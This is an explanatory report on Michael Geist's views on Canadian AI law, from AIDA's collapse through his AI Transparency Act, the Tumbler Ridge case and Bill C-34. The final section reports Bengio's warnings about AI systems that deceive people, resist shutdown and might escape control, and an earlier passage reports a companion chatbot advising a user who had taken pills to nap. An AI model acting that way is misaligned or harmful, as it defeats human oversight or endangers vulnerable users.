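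Geist (2023), in *Canada Plans to Regulate Search and Social Media Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found it strange to put a search ranking in the same category as a hiring decision or a police tool. Companies would face risk-reduction and record-keeping duties, audits, and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. He recalled that the government had insisted during the Online Streaming Act debate that it would not regulate algorithms. Only about a week earlier, Champagne had told the committee that AIDA would not regulate systems that decide what music or movies people might enjoy. That is hard to reconcile with a class that covers content ranking.

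Geist wanted some regulation of the platforms. He told members that search and social media companies needed "algorithmic transparency" and that anti-competitive search results were a real concern, according to openparliament.ca, a website that republishes parliamentary debates. But he said he knew of nobody else in the world who treated these systems as high-impact. He overlooked a June 2023 vote in which the European Parliament backed adding the largest social media platforms' recommendation systems to the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act. The final Act left them out, so Canada would still have been unusual.

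Brenda McPhail of McMaster University, who testified alongside Geist, was less sure than he was about excluding ranking systems from the law, though she wasn't certain it should cover them. She said a recommendation system could push people towards tolerance or prejudice, and that the effect could add up at election time. She said the question was still open because there had been a lack of public discussion. The government kept search and social media in the text it sent to the committee in November.

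### How the bill died

Scassa wanted the government to scrap AIDA and consult properly. Barry Sookman, Geist's old opponent on copyright, published a long list of suggested changes in January 2023. After the amendments came out, Sookman (2023) granted in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0* that they clarified the government's intentions, but he still found problems with them.

In *Missed opportunities in AI regulation* (2025), Ana Brandusescu and Renée Sieber of McGill University argue that AIDA favoured the AI industry and ignored workers, including the low-paid people abroad who label data and moderate content. They also consider the department's roles of promoting and regulating AI incompatible. Champagne had cited more than 300 meetings on the bill as proof that he had listened, but Brandusescu and Sieber report that these were by invitation and that only nine included members of civil society.

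In April 2024 nearly 60 organizations, companies and experts asked Champagne to withdraw AIDA, according to a statement from the civil liberties coalition ICLMG, *Key stakeholders call for withdrawal of controversial AI legislation* (2024). Bengio remained the most prominent supporter of the law. He had told the committee in February that Canada urgently needed it, with some amendments, according to Tech Newsday's *Pass Canadian AI law as soon as possible, expert tells Parliament* (2024).

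The committee started clause-by-clause review that April and paused it at the end of May. By November it had considered just 11 amendments, and it put off the rest until at least February 2025 but never got back to them. Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation. Bill C-27 died in committee, which ended both AIDA and the privacy reform that Geist had wanted to put first. An election that spring ruled out reviving the bill.

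Brandusescu and Sieber argue that AIDA's flaws led to the criticism and delays that caused it to fail. Good evidence supports part of this argument. Critics persuaded the government to rewrite much of AIDA, which slowed the hearings, and after 20 months the bill was still in committee and vulnerable to any political upheaval. But Trudeau's resignation had nothing to do with AI, and prorogation also killed bills on cyber security and online harms. The committee also had other business, and the government never agreed to withdraw AIDA.

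It is even harder to credit Geist in particular. Members of Parliament clearly read or listened to him. At the October hearing, the Conservative Ryan Williams asked him whether the minister had broken the bill, echoing the title of Geist's post. But business groups and other academics were making many of the same complaints, and opposition members had their own reasons to resist. Mondaq's timeline lists AIDA and the proposed privacy tribunal as two issues that still divided the parties in November 2024. On the tribunal, Geist had been closer to the government, telling the committee he could accept one if the courts treated it as an expert body and deferred to its decisions.

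## Proposals and testimony on AI, 2025 and 2026

Geist testified on AI before four parliamentary committees between October 2025 and May 2026 and set out much of what he wanted in place of AIDA. His main proposal is an AI Transparency Act, which is not a bill before Parliament.

### The pressure to "do something"

On March 23, 2026, Geist told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the pressure to regulate AI quickly was understandable but risky. His first example was AIDA, which he called a rushed response that largely copied the European Union's AI Act, a law that puts heavier duties on riskier AI systems. He thought reviving AIDA under another name could make Canada less competitive, and he noted that France had slowly backed away from the European approach.

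The two witnesses who appeared with Geist had a better opinion of the EU law. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, said it had the categories and the framework about right, and he could hardly imagine Canada managing without a general AI statute. Yoshua Bengio agreed. He said that all but one of the American companies had accepted Europe's requirements, and that the EU's code of practice mostly asked them to publish what they were already doing. His account weakens Geist's point about competitiveness, at least for large developers. It is less relevant to small Canadian companies, which have fewer lawyers.

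Geist had given the House Heritage committee a more general version of his argument on October 29, 2025. According to the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Canadian Heritage* (2025), he complained that people debating new technology too often treat it as a threat, and asked members to weigh the risks of a legal response too. He also doubted that the government was listening. That fall it ran a 30-day consultation on AI, received about 10,000 responses and used AI to analyze them. Geist credited it for publishing the raw responses, but he told the Industry committee that the official summaries felt like "what we want you to think we heard".

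His priorities changed over the spring. In March he put a new privacy law first, the AI Transparency Act second, and a clearer account of the laws and guidelines that already apply to AI third. By May 6, in the Senate statement he posted as *Why Social Media and AI Chatbot Bans for Kids Are Bad Policy* (2026), he put transparency first and privacy second. His third priority was now an enforceable "duty to act responsibly" for chatbot companies, which would legally require them to deal with the risks their products create.

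In March, Geist called it ill-conceived to bring chatbots under online harms legislation, because the previous bill exempted private messages and did not make companies monitor their users. His position had changed by April, when he told the Senate transport committee that the duty at the centre of that bill could be a starting point for AI, though he still opposed copying the social media rules.

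### Tumbler Ridge

Much of the urgency that spring came from a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to the culture minister from two McGill University researchers. Employees debated whether to tell the police. The company's leaders banned the account but did not contact police, because they decided that the conversations did not meet their threshold of an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

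AI minister Evan Solomon summoned OpenAI executives to Ottawa and was disappointed by the meeting. Justice minister Sean Fraser threatened to legislate if the company did not change its practices. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, wanted a federal threshold above which AI companies would have to report users to police, according to the local news site paNOW. He argued that a clear rule would protect the public and also protect the companies from privacy complaints. OpenAI said it would have reported the messages under its newer protocols, according to the business news outlet The Logic.

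Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, conceded that in hindsight a report to police would have done more good than banning the account. But he thought compulsory reporting would encourage companies to watch their users more closely, and that a low threshold could expose people to needless police investigations. He also doubted that the duty would stop at chatbots, since technology companies handle almost everything people write, including email, text messages and online documents.

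He proposed that companies publish their standards for escalating a case and the annual totals of their disclosures to police. He said repeatedly that a minister should not have needed a meeting with executives to learn OpenAI's policy. If the published standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones. This last step brings his position closer to Eby's than the title of his post suggests.

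His surveillance objection is weaker in this case than in general. OpenAI was already scanning conversations and had singled out this account, so a reporting duty would have changed only whether the company told the police. The objection is stronger for companies that do little scanning now and might start doing it to avoid liability. Publishing the policy would not have alerted the police. At best, someone might have challenged the threshold before the shooting. Owen and Hayes drew the opposite lesson from the case and urged the government to bring chatbots under its online harms bill immediately.

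### What the AI Transparency Act would require

Geist set out the three parts of the law in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (2026), his submission to a federal consultation that closed on September 22.

Geist drew the first part from Tumbler Ridge. It would require companies to publish their safety policies, including how they decide to go beyond flagging content or banning a user. *Government Has a Choice* (2026) also lists their age limits and their protocols for conversations about suicide. Some age limits are already public. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be at least 18, while OpenAI sets the minimum at 13 and requires parental consent for users under 18.

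Geist told the Senate transport committee that many published policies look good on paper but that companies enforce them inconsistently, so he wants an enforceable duty in addition to published policies. That duty would need some minimum requirements of its own, because if the law only held companies to their own promises, a company could protect itself by promising less.

The second part builds on his 2024 suggestion that companies disclose the works in their training data. Creators could then ask to have theirs removed. At the Heritage committee, Geist had also returned to his idea of a separate opt-out for AI training, because many AI companies were relying on robots.txt, the file that website owners write for search engines. Disclosure after the fact would mainly help creators with future models, because deleting a book from a dataset does not remove what an existing model has learned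 from it.

Under the third part, companies would report each year on government and police demands for user data, including how often they receive them. Tumbler Ridge raised a different issue, because the company there had to decide whether to approach the police itself.

### Privacy and data sovereignty

Geist wants privacy law to treat what goes into an AI model differently from what comes out. On the first, he told senators in April that Japan, Britain and the EU were loosening their rules on training models with personal information and that Canada would face pressure to follow. He recommended flexibility there. (He does not extend this to the prompts people type into a chatbot, which he compares to private messages.)

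In *Addressing the AI Policy Challenge* (2026), Geist argued that "AI's real privacy threat isn't what it learns. It's what it figures out." Privacy laws generally give companies more freedom with data once they have removed the details that identify people. But an AI system can search the internet, combine pieces of information that are harmless separately, and work out whom they describe. Geist proposed "inference auditing" but did not say in his statement who would carry out the audits or what a company would have to do to pass one, so this stricter half of his proposal is much harder to turn into law than the looser half.

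Geist also wants to fix weak enforcement. Under the current law, the federal Privacy Commissioner cannot issue orders to companies and has to start again in court after finding a violation. Geist told senators that, as a result, the Facebook case over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained users' data, had run for a decade.

He applies the same reasoning to data sovereignty, the idea that Canadian data should remain under Canadian control. Many politicians want Canadian-owned data centres to achieve this. Geist answered that even keeping the servers in Gatineau, across the river from Parliament, would not help if Canadian privacy law did not apply to the data. Kelly DeRidder, a Conservative member of the Industry committee, suggested that a Canadian company with no foreign operations would avoid the problem. Geist replied that any company big enough to keep the data secure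 would have enough American connections to fall under American laws such as the CLOUD Act, which can require companies to hand over data they store abroad.

Bennett agreed with him that infrastructure alone was not enough. But a stronger Canadian law would give the company a legal duty that competed with an American court order, without cancelling the order. Which one the company obeyed would depend largely on which country's penalties it feared more.

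Bill C-36 is the government's proposal for privacy reform. When the government described privacy as a fundamental right in June, Geist suggested in the title of a post that, given its record, this was "virtue signalling". In his September submission, he argued that the bill was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent until at least 2030. Parliament was still debating privacy reform in late October 2026.

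### "More Canada in the training data"

Since 2017 Geist has argued that copyright could drive AI development out of Canada, and he still wants a text and data mining exception to prevent it. He now also gives a cultural reason. He told the Heritage committee, and later the Senate, that requiring licences for training would make Canadian works more expensive or harder to use, so developers would leave them out and AI outputs would contain less about Canada. He compared this to Meta's decision to block news after the Online News Act.

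Julia Werneburg of SOCAN, which collects licence fees for songwriters, composers and music publishers, testified beside him in April. She said most AI companies were not paying for the music they used, and cited an industry study estimating that up to 24% of music creators' revenue was at risk. She said an exception would cut the new licensing market "off at the knees" before the courts had clarified the law. She pointed out that Australia and Britain had recently decided against an exception, and that the EU's exception lets rights holders opt out.

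Geist and SOCAN agreed about disclosure, which SOCAN (2026) wants so that creators can prove that a company used their work and negotiate a price. Geist also expected more licensing deals, but thought they would come without government help where Canadian material had value. But a developer has little reason to buy a licence if the law already allows the copying. Geist's support for opt-outs suggests he might accept something like the EU's exception, which leaves owners some room to bargain.

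Margaret McGuffin of Music Publishers Canada told the same Senate committee the next day that AI companies had already scraped nearly every song written by a Canadian songwriter. If she is right, Canadian music is in the training data, and Geist's warning applies to future models. Her claim also fits his view that developers use material freely when it costs them nothing, although she considers it theft.

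Hugh Stephens, who writes a blog on copyright, replied to Geist in *We need more Canada in the Training Data* (2025). He accepted the goal but wanted to reach it through licensing. Geist had stressed that AI outputs rarely infringe copyright. Stephens answered that developers make full copies of works during training, which infringes copyright unless fair dealing covers it. He also denied that creators were asking for a new law to make developers pay, and said they wanted Parliament to leave the existing law alone. He blamed the 2012 education exception for wrecking the market for educational licences.

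Stephens cited a proposed agreement between HarperCollins, Microsoft and selected non-fiction authors as evidence that developers will pay. Such deals show that developers buy material they particularly want, but not what would happen to poetry from a small press in Saskatchewan, the kind of work for which Geist's argument is strongest. The comparison with Meta supports his argument less, since Google agreed to pay under the same law. Copyright is also territorial, so a Canadian licensing rule might not apply to a model that a company trains in California, and the company would then have no reason to leave Canadian works out.

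Carys Craig, the Osgoode Hall law professor who contributed to Geist's 2005 book, agreed with him that Parliament should confirm that data mining does not infringe copyright. She told the Industry committee that compulsory licensing would favour the richest companies and shut out academic researchers and start-ups.

### Chatbot bans and Bill C-34

Geist spent most of his time at the Senate's Social Affairs committee in May opposing a ban on children using AI chatbots. By his account, a senator had asked the previous panel who supported a ban, and almost every hand went up. Michelle Ponti of the Canadian Paediatric Society spoke just before him. According to the Senate transcript, she had tested a companion chatbot by telling it she had just taken a handful of pills, and it advised her to lie down and have a nap.

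Geist agreed that the dangers were real but thought a ban would handle them badly. A service has to check everyone's age to keep children out, and chatbots are now part of search engines and office software. He argued that teenagers would move to offshore services or to models running on their own laptops, with no safety staff. He also cited Australia, where about 70% of previously active under-16s still had access to at least one regulated platform three months into a social media ban. That evidence is early and concerns a different technology. Ponti's example is a good reason to regulate what chatbots tell people, which Geist also wanted, but it doesn't settle whether children should stay away until companies have fixed the problem.

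The government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. In *Everything All At Once*, Geist (2026) approved of parts of it.

| Part of the bill | What it would do | Geist's view |
|---|---|---|
| Platform duties | Make platforms assess and reduce exposure to seven kinds of harmful content | A credible starting point |
| Police notification | Make operators disclose any criteria for contacting police, and how often they do so | Better than compulsory reporting |
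| Under-16 accounts | Require age checks on social media services that cabinet selects | Bad policy and a privacy risk |
| Chatbots | Interrupt conversations about suicide, self-harm or serious violence and direct the user to human help | Reasonable duties with unclear coverage |
| Digital Safety Commission | Create one body to issue guidance, hear complaints, audit and fine companies | Too much power with too few limits |

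The police notification rule is close to what he proposed after Tumbler Ridge. A review after five years would consider whether to make reporting compulsory. The bill also contains no chatbot ban.

He mainly objected, as he had with AIDA, that the bill left too much for later. In *The Law to Be Named Later* (2026), he counted 50 key decisions that it leaves to cabinet or to a commission that does not yet exist. They include which platforms the age limit covers and what a platform must do to qualify for an exemption. He said one member of Parliament replied that settling everything in the bill would take 1,500 pages. Regulations are a sensible place for technical standards that will change, but leaving out any criteria for choosing the platforms is harder to defend.

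Geist also objected that the chatbot rules cover any system "capable" of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, which would include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as well as companion apps. But a definition limited to products sold as companions would have missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's use of ChatGPT, the case that did most to bring chatbots into the bill.

In *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), the Government of Canada argues that voluntary action by companies has not kept up with online harm and that chatbots sometimes reinforce harmful behaviour. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), culture minister Marc Miller told the Heritage committee that if platforms could not meet a basic standard, "we have a hell of a problem as a society".

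After three days of debate in October, the bill went to the Heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. Collins (2026) reported in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34* that Conservative and Bloc Québécois members had questions about the new regulator. The digital-rights group OpenMedia asked the committee to make the commission more independent and to rethink the age checks. Geist testified on December 1, right after Miller, about the under-16 ban, the decisions left to regulation, and how to address online hate without censorship. On December 5 the bill was still in committee and had yet to go through third reading or the Senate.

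### Bengio and catastrophic risk

Members of the Industry committee put most of their questions to Bengio at the March hearing. He and Geist both wanted more transparency, but Geist was worried about privacy, copyright and badly drafted laws, while Bengio was worried about AI systems that deceive people, resist being shut down and could eventually escape human control. Bengio cited a poll in which 40% of AI researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

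Bengio accordingly wanted companies to disclose how they manage risk and demonstrate that their systems will not cause harms scientists can anticipate, whereas a company could comply with all three parts of Geist's Act without testing whether its model might evade control. The two also disagreed about pace. Geist warned against wasting Canada's opportunity on the wrong legislation, while Bengio said "we need to go faster" and pointed to how quickly governments had moved in the pandemic.

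Geist did not respond to Bengio's warnings at the hearing, and no member asked him to. He came closer to the subject on April 21, when Senator Jim Quinn asked whether self-learning AI might take over security and financial systems. Geist cited Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic was holding it back from the public to give other companies time to fix their systems. Geist thought that sounded responsible, but he was uneasy that a private company was making the decision without any governance structure. He agreed with Quinn that "we ought to be thinking bigger", and then returned to privacy. He did not say whether he thought an AI system could escape its developers' control.
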